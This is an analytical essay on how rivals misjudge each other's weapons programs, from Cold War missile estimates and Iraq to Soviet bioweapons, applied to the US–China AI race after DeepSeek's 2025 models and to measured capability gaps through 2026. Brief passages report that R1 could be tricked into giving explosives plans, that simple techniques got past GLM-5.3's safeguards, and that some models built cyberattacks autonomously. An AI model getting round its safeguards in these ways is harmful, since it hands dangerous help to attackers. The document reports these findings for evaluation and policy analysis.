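- **Worst-case reading.** Iraq had bought aluminium tubes that could be centrifuge parts or rocket bodies. Most agencies chose centrifuges, although the Energy Department's specialists, who knew centrifuges best, thought the tubes were probably for rockets.
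- **A dishonest source.** Much of the case for mobile germ factories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom American analysts had not been able to question.
- **Deception by the rival.** Saddam Hussein had destroyed weapons secretly and kept poor records, so he could not prove they were gone. He also wanted Iran to think he might still have some.

Official inquiries in 2004 and 2005 found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions about Iraq. But Paul Pillar, who had been the senior intelligence analyst for the region, argued that the government had already decided on war and used intelligence to sell it. If he is right, a more accurate estimate might not have prevented the invasion, and Iraq is an example of officials exaggerating a threat as much as of analysts misjudging it.

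The 2003 invasion of Iraq comes closest of these cases to hasty deployment. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections. In early March 2003, the head of the nuclear inspectors reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. The inspectors wanted a few more months, but the United States went to war before they had finished. The inspections were quickly producing good information about Iraq, which the people who had assumed the worst did not trust.

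### Soviet biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention banning such weapons, with no provision for routine inspections. The American program had in fact stopped, but the Soviet one grew. In the early 1970s the Soviet government created Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, and over the next two decades the wider program employed tens of thousands of people to work on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

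American officials suspected some cheating. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised the matter publicly the next year, the Soviets blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found that explanation plausible. Western governments took about fifteen years to grasp the scale of the program, and did so only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989.

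Western analysts underestimated the Soviet biological weapons program, but Soviet officials may have been making the opposite error about the United States. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, gives the fullest testimony. He wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had secretly continued their program. In December 1991 he visited the old American sites during an exchange of inspections and found nothing that looked like a weapons program. By his account, his superiors wanted a report saying there was one. He left for the United States the following year.

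American intelligence may have encouraged the Soviet belief that the United States had a secret biological weapons program. Garthoff described an FBI operation that used double agents to tell Soviet intelligence that such a program existed, apparently to make the Soviets waste money. If Soviet leaders heard the story and believed it, the deception helped to expand the Soviet Union's own biological weapons program.

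It is uncertain how much the doubt mattered. No known record of the leaders' discussions shows that they approved the expansion because they feared an American program. They had other reasons to approve it. Soviet biologists wanted money for genetics and promised new weapons in return, and a treaty without inspections made cheating low-risk. Officials who were themselves breaking the convention would also find it natural to assume that the Americans were too (mirror-imaging), and this assumption eased their consciences. Alibek's testimony is good evidence that people inside the program believed in an American threat, but weaker evidence that the belief caused the program.

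Even so, the case is closely relevant to models of two rivals who must each decide whether to stop. The United States stopped, announced it, and converted its laboratories to other work, but twenty years later experienced people on the other side still did not believe it had stopped.

### Errors in both directions

| Case | Estimate | What was later found | Error | What was hurried or neglected |
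|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bombers, 1956 | 500 by about 1960 | Under 100 Bisons and about 100 Bears | Too high: worst-case reading, mirror-imaging, Air Force interest, possibly deception | Hurried: pressure for more B-52s |
| Soviet ICBMs, 1960 | 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 | 4 | Too high: worst-case reading, Air Force interest, deception | Hurried: missile programs and a spy flight |
| Team B, 1976 | About 500 Backfires by early 1984 | 235 | Too high: worst-case reading by a one-sided panel | Hurried: support for an arms build-up |
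| Iraq, 2002 | Chemical and biological stockpiles, a revived nuclear program | No stockpiles or active nuclear program | Too high: worst-case reading, a false source, deception | Hurried: war before inspections ended |
| First Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 | August 1949 | Too low: condescension, ignorance of spying | Neglected: planning for an early Soviet bomb |
| Iraq before 1991 | No bomb until the late 1990s | Perhaps one to several years away | Too low: mirror-imaging, deception | Neglected: most of the nuclear sites |
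| Soviet biological weapons, 1970s and 1980s | Some suspected cheating | A program employing tens of thousands | Too low: deception | Neglected: defences and early diplomatic pressure |

Four estimates here are too high and three too low, but this doesn't mean that a frightening estimate has a four in seven chance of being wrong. Historians know these cases because they went badly, and a correct estimate rarely gets a book or an official inquiry. For instance, the September 1961 estimate of Soviet missiles is famous for its sharp cut to the ICBM figure, but it also put the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within reach of Europe. That figure was about the same as before and strongly supported by the new evidence, and hardly anyone remembers it because nothing went wrong.

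The sample is skewed in other ways too. Outsiders discover an overestimate when they count the weapons, but they may never discover a program that stayed hidden, so some underestimates are probably missing from the record. Nearly all the cases are American because the United States has declassified so much. The cases are not independent either. Missile estimates reused the figure of 500 from bomber estimates, and the failure to see Iraq's program in 1991 helped cause the false alarm of 2002. Some of the same people were also involved in several cases. Paul Nitze, for example, led the drafting of NSC 68 in 1950, helped write the Gaither report and advised Team B.

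The cases can show that analysts have sometimes assumed the worst and that leaders have sometimes acted on the result, but they cannot show how often either happened. A usable base rate would require a list of every estimate an agency made over some period, compiled before anyone knew the outcomes, with each estimate scored afterwards.

Past cases suggest that a badly wrong estimate often pushes the next one too far the other way. Embarrassment over the missile gap preceded the low forecasts of the 1960s, which provoked Team B. If the pattern holds for AI, worst-case assessments may be most dangerous just after a rival has surprised everyone. This is only a suspicion, because there are so few cases.

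### What satellites could count

The quickest correction in the record came from satellites. Before them, the United States depended on U-2 flights, which violated Soviet airspace and which the Soviets could track. According to the CIA's 1992 history of the U-2, Eisenhower stopped reconnaissance flights over communist countries in December 1956 because he thought them provocative. He allowed some again in May 1957, partly because the Soviets often boasted about their missiles and he had "no hard data". He later suspended flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months, at the height of the missile controversy.

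The first successful Corona satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights over it. This still did not settle the argument over how many missiles the Soviets had. Analysts could confirm a missile site from one photograph, but they needed pictures of every likely site to rule out others. In June 1961 the agencies' estimates of how many Soviet ICBMs were ready to fire that month ranged from "a few" to 125.

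Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing, and his report carried more weight as supporting photographs accumulated. In September, the CIA's acting director, Charles Cabell, warned the White House in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 61* (1961) that the current figure of 50 to 100 was probably too high. Later that month, the agencies cut it to between 10 and 25 in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department's Office of the Historian has since published. The agencies had good coverage of just over half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be.

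The new forecast for mid-1963 was 75 to 125 launchers, down from the official forecast of 350 to 450 made nineteen months earlier. The actual number was 91. The Air Force again dissented from the new forecast, predicting about 250, but better observation had reduced the disagreement from hundreds of missiles to a range that mattered much less.

Satellites tracked ICBMs well because the missiles were large, sat at fixed sites and needed railways, roads and launch pads. They were much less help with Team B's questions about what Soviet leaders wanted, and they did little to expose work done indoors. Coalition planes bombed one of Iraq's main calutron plants in 1991 without knowing what it was. American analysts could see Biopreparat's buildings from space, but an anthrax weapons plant looks much like a vaccine factory, and they learned what was inside from a defector. AI is more like these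 two programs than like missiles, since a satellite can photograph a data centre but not the model being trained in it.

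## The reaction to DeepSeek in 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer in Hangzhou financed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, alarmed the United States with an AI model. DeepSeek makes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, and publishes papers on how it trains them, so the case is weak evidence about how people react to a truly secret program. But its chips, data and total spending were unclear, and Americans made very different assumptions about them.

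### From a technical report to a market crash

DeepSeek released its V3 model in the last week of December 2024, and few people other than specialists noticed. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described it as comparable to leading American models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and gave a training cost of $5.576 million.

On 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's inauguration, DeepSeek released R1, which it had built on V3. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model four months earlier. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and people could use it free of charge in an app that showed its working. Alarm built up over the next ten days:

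- **23 January.** Alexandr Wang, head of the American company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which American law barred Nvidia from selling to China.
- **26 January.** The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".
- **27 January.** Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out about $590 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Trump told House Republicans that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. That night OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised R1 and added, "we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*.
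- **28 January.** David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had copied from OpenAI's models.
- **29 and 30 January.** Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut off trade in AI technology with China. The leaders of the House committee on China, one from each party, asked the White House to consider restricting another Nvidia chip, the H20.

The market crash is the most famous part of the reaction to DeepSeek, but it is poor evidence of worst-case assessment. The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI* explains that investors sold Nvidia because DeepSeek's popularity appeared to undermine the assumption that better AI needs ever more computing power. They were worried about demand for chips, which is different from concluding that China was about to build something dangerous. Nvidia's shares were back at record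 highs by the end of June. Trump was alarmed, but he also said that cheaper methods would be good for American companies.

The comparison between DeepSeek's R1 and Sputnik is loose, because the Soviet Union did something new in 1957, while R1 repeated what OpenAI had already done. But people drew similar inferences from both. After Sputnik, American analysts imagined hundreds of missiles behind one visible success, and after R1 some Americans imagined a large hidden stock of chips.

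### What the cost figure covered

DeepSeek calculated its costs by counting the hours its chips ran and multiplying them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. The first three rows below come from the V3 report, and the others come from an updated version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

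| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, final adjustments | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Preparing data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

The V3 figure left out earlier research and all DeepSeek's trial runs to test designs and data. It was also based on a rental price, so it did not show the cost of owning the machines. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated that 50,000 chips of this generation would cost about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 chips used to train V3 would have cost about $41 million. The total also does not appear to include the cost of making an earlier model in the R1 series, from which V3 learned some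 of its reasoning. DeepSeek's figure for R1 left out preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which were run on different chips.

In January, many people compared the $6 million with the billions that American companies spend on everything, including chips, staff and failed experiments. Many also gave it as the cost of R1, but it was the cost of V3, and DeepSeek had not yet published a figure for R1. When DeepSeek did so in September, some headlines made a new mistake by leaving out the cost of the base model. The subtitle of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gave R1's cost as $300,000, which, according to the article itself, was on top of about $6 million for the base model. A Reuters story published by CTV News, *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, set the new figure beside Altman's remark that "foundational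 model training" had cost OpenAI much more than $100 million, although the $294,000 did not include any foundational training.

All of these mistakes made DeepSeek look more efficient than its own papers did. Secrecy can't explain them, because the V3 report had been public for a month when the market fell. The report gives the $5.576 million figure and states in the next sentence what it excludes.

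### A cheap breakthrough or ordinary progress

The most alarming reading of the cost was that DeepSeek had found a way to build frontier models for almost nothing, so that American spending and export controls no longer mattered. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published on 29 January, argued that V3 was roughly what anyone following the field should have expected. His reasoning went as follows:

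1. The cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling by a factor of about four each year.
2. V3 came about a year after the American models it resembled, so it should have cost about a quarter as much.
3. V3 was also somewhat worse than those models. Amodei guessed that this was worth another factor of two, which he thought generous to DeepSeek.
4. A model costing an eighth as much would therefore be exactly on trend.

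Dario Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $30 million, DeepSeek-V3 cost a little under a fifth as much, a smaller reduction than the trend in training costs would predict.

Amodei had an interest in this conclusion because he runs one of DeepSeek's competitors, and the factor of four was his own guess. The conclusion also depends on which model V3 is compared with. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, took 30.84 million GPU hours to train on better chips and performed no better than V3. Llama took 11 times as many hours as V3 but was released only five months earlier, and Amodei's trend predicts less than a factor of two over that period. Much of the difference probably comes from design, since Llama uses all its parameters for every word it processes,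 while V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. DeepSeek did not invent this technique but took it further than others had.

There is also little reason to think the reported hours were false. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict that training a model of V3's size on that much text would take about 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million DeepSeek had reported.

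In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its tests of DeepSeek's models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Cost here means what a user pays to get work done, so the finding does not contradict the training figures, but it does weaken the idea that DeepSeek had a lasting cost advantage. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so it was not disinterested, but its result agrees with Amodei's forecast that American companies would soon match DeepSeek's savings.

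R1 was still important to researchers. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that almost all of the year's work on its training method might have drawn on R1 in some way. V3 and R1 were very good engineering at a price that specialists could have predicted, and Amodei thought the real news was that the first company to reach that price was Chinese. He told the interviewer Jordan Schneider that DeepSeek might now belong on the short list of companies able to build near-frontier models, but that people were "way overreacting".

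Competent people still disagreed about how far behind DeepSeek was. Amodei compared V3 with American models seven to ten months older. Clark (2025), Anthropic's head of policy, put R1 about six months behind on some tests of dangerous abilities in his testimony to Congress, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*. *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025) recounts that the House committee's report on DeepSeek cited an unnamed American AI executive who thought China was only three months behind. The three were measuring different things, but the executive gave the shortest estimate and showed the least evidence for it.

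### Hidden chips

Another explanation for R1 was that DeepSeek had far more computing power than it admitted. The best-known version was Wang's claim that it had 50,000 H100s. The figure matches a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, but that report counted a mix of three related chips, the H100, H800 and H20. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023 and could still sell H20s in January 2025, but DeepSeek could never have bought H100s legally. By Amodei's account, only about 10,000 of the chips were H100s, so the popular claim overstated the illegal stock about fivefold. Amodei had also said "50,000 H100's" in interviews, and he corrected himself in a footnote.

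In June 2025 American officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In September DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, an older restricted chip, and had used them in the early stages of the R1 project. Companies in China could buy A100s until October 2022, so this doesn't prove smuggling. DeepSeek probably had more chips than it first described, and some of them may have been obtained illegally, but nobody has shown that it used a secret stock for the training runs it reported.

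If DeepSeek had a hidden stock of 50,000 advanced chips, its total spending was not vastly different from that of American labs, as Amodei pointed out. The idea that it made a cheap breakthrough is then less frightening. People can reasonably fear Chinese efficiency or Chinese chip smuggling, but strong evidence for one should reduce their fear of the other.

### Copied answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and Sacks and OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of doing this with OpenAI's models without permission. Quanta Magazine noted that researchers had studied distillation for a decade and that large companies routinely use it on their own models, though much of the coverage treated it as a shocking new method.

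DeepSeek gave a different explanation of where R1-Zero's reasoning came from. It trained V3's base model on problems whose answers a computer could check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and the training made it more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones. The model had no examples of reasoning to imitate, but its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its paper in Nature that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It admitted that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers that OpenAI's models had written.

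DeepSeek has not released its training data, so outsiders can't confirm whether R1 was trained on output from OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the R1 paper and works at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure. But other laboratories had tried DeepSeek's method, and their results suggested that it worked well enough without copying. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, which would have made it hard to collect.

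The House committee on China investigated both accusations and reported in April 2025. Its certainty varied from one document to another:

- In the report itself, the House Select Committee on the CCP judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. It wrote that DeepSeek "appears" to rely on Nvidia chips and "reportedly" used tens of thousands of restricted ones.
- The Democratic members' press release, House Select Committee on the CCP's *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), described the model as "likely" trained on such material.
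- The Republican majority's release, House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), announced that DeepSeek "was trained using material unlawfully obtained from U.S. AI models". The chairman, John Moolenaar, added, "We now know this tool exploited U.S. AI models".

This is a small, well-documented case of threat inflation. The majority published a report that said "highly likely" and dropped that qualification the same day. Part of the evidence came from OpenAI, as Claims Journal (2025) notes. OpenAI was DeepSeek's competitor, which is a reason to keep the qualification, though it does not make the evidence false. The House Select Committee on China returned to both subjects a year later in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), which covers Chinese efforts to acquire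 AI more generally.

### A careless rival

Critics had better evidence that DeepSeek was careless than that it was ahead. Clark told Congress that DeepSeek, unlike the leading American labs, had published no policy committing it to test its models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic tested an updated version of R1 on 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons that experts had rated as concerning. R1 refused 4, while two of Anthropic's own models refused 12 and 13. In the Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and acknowledged that attackers could trick R1 into giving plans for making explosives. DeepSeek added details about safety after the reviewers commented, months after anyone could download the model.

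Clark argued for more government testing of both foreign and domestic models. A worried American might instead have argued for finishing the race quickly, before a reckless competitor caused a disaster, as leaders sometimes do in the model of Stafford and colleagues. Clark also wanted federal agencies to adopt AI faster. For example, he proposed approving whole families of models for government use, so that agencies would not wait months for a new authorisation with each update. This would remove some checks, though mainly on software security, and he argued for it largely on grounds of usefulness to the government.

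### What American developers and officials changed

For the alarm over DeepSeek to count as a cause of hasty deployment, some developer must have done less safety work because of it. The main changes of the following months were these:

| Change | Planned before R1? | Could rivalry among American firms explain it? | Evidence of shortened testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-mini, 31 January | Yes | Yes | None |
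| OpenAI's deep research, 2 February | Unknown | Yes | None, but the safety report came late |
| OpenAI's o3, 16 April | Yes, though the plan changed | Yes | Yes, but no known link to DeepSeek |
| More spending on data centres | Mostly | Yes | None |
| Cheaper and free reasoning models | Partly | Yes | None |
| OpenAI's open-weight models, August | Apparently not | Partly | None; OpenAI delayed them for more tests |
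| Limits on H20 chips, April | Under discussion | No | Not applicable |
| Repeal of Biden's AI order, 20 January | Yes | No | None, but it ended a duty to report test results |

The most direct evidence of haste is a public message about DeepSeek in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to "pull up some releases." He did not say which ones. BGR, a technology news site, guessed that he meant the o3 family, which OpenAI had already shown to the public before DeepSeek released R1.

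The first of that family, o3-mini, came out on 31 January. OpenAI had said on 20 December that it was aiming for the end of January, and it had invited outside researchers to test the model for safety. On 17 January, Altman thanked those researchers and said the final version was ready and would ship in about two weeks. R1 was released on 20 January, after those tests were over, so it cannot have shortened them.

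Deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, is a less clear case. OpenAI launched it for its highest-paying customers on 2 February but did not publish the safety report until 25 February. OpenAI said it had tested the tool before the launch. Publishing late makes that harder to check but does not show that OpenAI tested less. Google had launched a similar tool under the same name in December, so OpenAI had a reason to hurry even without DeepSeek.

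The best evidence of shortened testing in this period concerns o3. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to examine its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. The newspaper attributed the shorter testing to competition with companies such as Meta, Google and xAI. DeepSeek may have added to the pressure, but nobody has produced a schedule, message or witness showing that OpenAI cut a test because of it.

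Anthropic became more cautious in at least one respect. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May, it applied stricter safeguards than it had for any earlier model, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

Investors feared on 27 January that American companies would cut their budgets. The companies increased them instead, but they had announced most of the increases before that date. Microsoft announced about $80 billion for data centres on 3 January. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion, on 21 January, and Meta announced up to $65 billion three days later. Companies do not settle plans of that size within days of a rival's release. Amodei expected companies to use any savings from DeepSeek's methods to train better models for the same money. More spending may lead to dangerous systems sooner, but it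 doesn't by itself reduce the testing each one gets.

Altman promised on 23 January that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini, the first reasoning model OpenAI offered them. R1 was already free, which may have prompted the decision. Prices had been falling anyway. Amodei noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost users about a tenth as much as the original GPT-4, which was 15 months older and scored lower on almost every test.

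DeepSeek's influence is easiest to document in OpenAI's decisions about openness. On 31 January Altman credited R1 with changing OpenAI's position on showing users more of its models' reasoning, and said he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models. In March he announced an open-weight language model, the company's first since 2019. DeepSeek was not the only influence, since Meta had been releasing such models for years.

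Competition from DeepSeek led OpenAI to release model weights, but in July 2025 Altman postponed the release to run more safety tests, and the company published two models on 5 August. Releasing a model's weights is riskier than offering it through an app, because the developer cannot take them back. If fear of DeepSeek were making OpenAI careless, the carelessness should have appeared in this release.

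On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, but it cannot have caused the repeal, which the Republican platform had promised in 2024. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, later cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right to revoke the order, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

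In April 2025 the administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which the company expected to cost it up to $5.5 billion. Officials had discussed such limits under Biden, and the committee leaders' request in January shows that DeepSeek strengthened the case for them. Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025) records that the committee's report came out at almost the same time as the restriction. Export controls can slow a rival without requiring American developers to skip any tests.

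### One event, opposite policies

On 29 January, Amodei argued that DeepSeek made export controls "even more existentially important". The same day, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem, and that money never had been. Supporters and critics of the controls could both use this remark, since it suggests that the controls were hurting DeepSeek and that DeepSeek had a strong incentive to find ways around them.

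Others drew further conclusions, and most of them recommended what they had already favoured before January. Sacks saw a reason to regulate American companies less. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought R1 showed that open models were overtaking closed ones, and that people who saw only a Chinese victory had misread it. The House committee wanted tighter export controls and preparation for "strategic surprise" in AI.

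Amodei was calm about DeepSeek but favored a severe policy. Although he thought V3 was on trend and the public reaction excessive, he also thought it would be extremely dangerous for China to catch up in a few years. He told Schneider that a two-year American lead would let developers spend perhaps six months of it making their systems safe, whereas an even race would leave no time. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, a leader can take more precautions when its lead is larger. Amodei also accepted the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down on its own. Someone who reasons this way may resist slowing down even if they judge the rival accurately.

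In July 2025, three months after restricting sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, the administration told the company that it would allow them again. Sacks defended selling American chips to China by arguing that Chinese AI would otherwise run on Chinese chips. DeepSeek kept improving, and in 2026 NIST called its V4 the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had tested.

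## How far behind Chinese models have measured

In January 2025 Americans were mostly guessing how far behind DeepSeek was. Since then several organisations have given Chinese and American models the same tests, and they usually find the best Chinese models four to eight months behind. Some public rankings show a gap of only about 3%, but both results can be correct.

### From points to months

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of dozens of tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models.

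At 14 points a year, a model 10 points behind the frontier is 10 ÷ 14 = 0.71 years behind, or about 8.6 months. If the frontier moved twice as fast, at 28 points a year, the same 10 points would be only 4.3 months. A newspaper could then truthfully report that the American lead had halved, even though the Chinese model was no better than before. Such a speedup is realistic, since the frontier's pace nearly doubled in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

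A developer that is 8.6 months behind won't necessarily catch up in 8.6 months, because the frontier keeps moving. If the developer and the frontier both gain 14 points a year, the developer stays 8.6 months behind.

Converting points to months is only approximate, because progress comes in jumps. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January, open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, by an average of 8 points and four months. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap should equal almost seven months. The difference is probably because a big American release widens the gap in points overnight, even though the previous top level was reached only a few months earlier.

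Another method is to find the first American model that scored at least as high as a Chinese model and count the months since the American model's release. The table shows this gap for five Chinese models, using Epoch's scores as of 1 September 2026.

| Chinese model | Released in 2026 | Score | First American model to score as high | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April | 149.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.5 |
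| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 |
| Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August | 156.4 | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, updated | 13 August | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 6.2 |

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came closest. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek-V3. K3 scored 5.15 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the top American model on the index at the time, and that gap also works out to 4.4 months. K3's score has a 90% range of 154.7 to 159.7, so it would be seven months behind at the bottom of the range and less than three at the top.

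Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models trailed the frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

### How 3% and eight months can both be correct

Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the gap between the best Chinese and American models at about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September 2026. It had been about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Stanford University's AI Index reported a gap of 2.7% in March.

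A small percentage difference on Epoch's index can represent several months of progress. Kimi K3 scores 3.2% lower than Claude Fable 5, which is the same 4.4-month gap expressed as a percentage. The top score rises by only about 9% a year, so a 3% gain takes roughly four months. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores only 22% lower than Claude Fable 5, even though it is not a close competitor.

Easy tests also squeeze scores together. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, corrects for this by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, so that:

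- chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

CAISI reports ability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In its May evaluation, CAISI (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. If V4 Pro solves an easier task 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99.8% of the time, a gap of less than three percentage points.

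On problems from a Stanford mathematics contest, the Chinese model scored 96% and the American model 99%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. A ranking will therefore show near equality or a large American lead depending on which kind of test it relies on.

Overall, CAISI judged that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5 and was about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch's scores also place it next to GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results made it look only two months behind, level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, while DeepSeek could choose which results to publish.

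Z.ai, another Beijing developer, claimed that GLM-5.2 ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. Both Claude models were at most two months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored 91% on a public set of science questions, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

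### Kimi K3 and the hacking tests

Of the 35 tests in Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3, the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the commentator scaling01 (2026). The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models. A rank is a poor measure of a gap because it doesn't show how far ahead the other models are.

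Kimi K3 did much worse than the best American models at hacking when the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested it jointly (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that could run any code on the target, while K3 did this with none. In a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, against a network with nobody defending it.

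The gap in hacking had nevertheless been shrinking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would soon match the big jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

The Chinese lab Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but delayed releasing its weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model could build complete attacks without human help, which Mythos Preview had first done five months earlier. Simple techniques got past its safeguards at least 64%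 of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch reached a similar conclusion. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 was comparable to closed models from six to seven months earlier.

Moonshot followed in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found it comparable to an Anthropic model from June and concluded that the gap had broadly held. The delay before dangerous abilities become freely available has therefore stayed fairly steady, but the abilities are much greater than a year ago.

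### Distillation and training to the test

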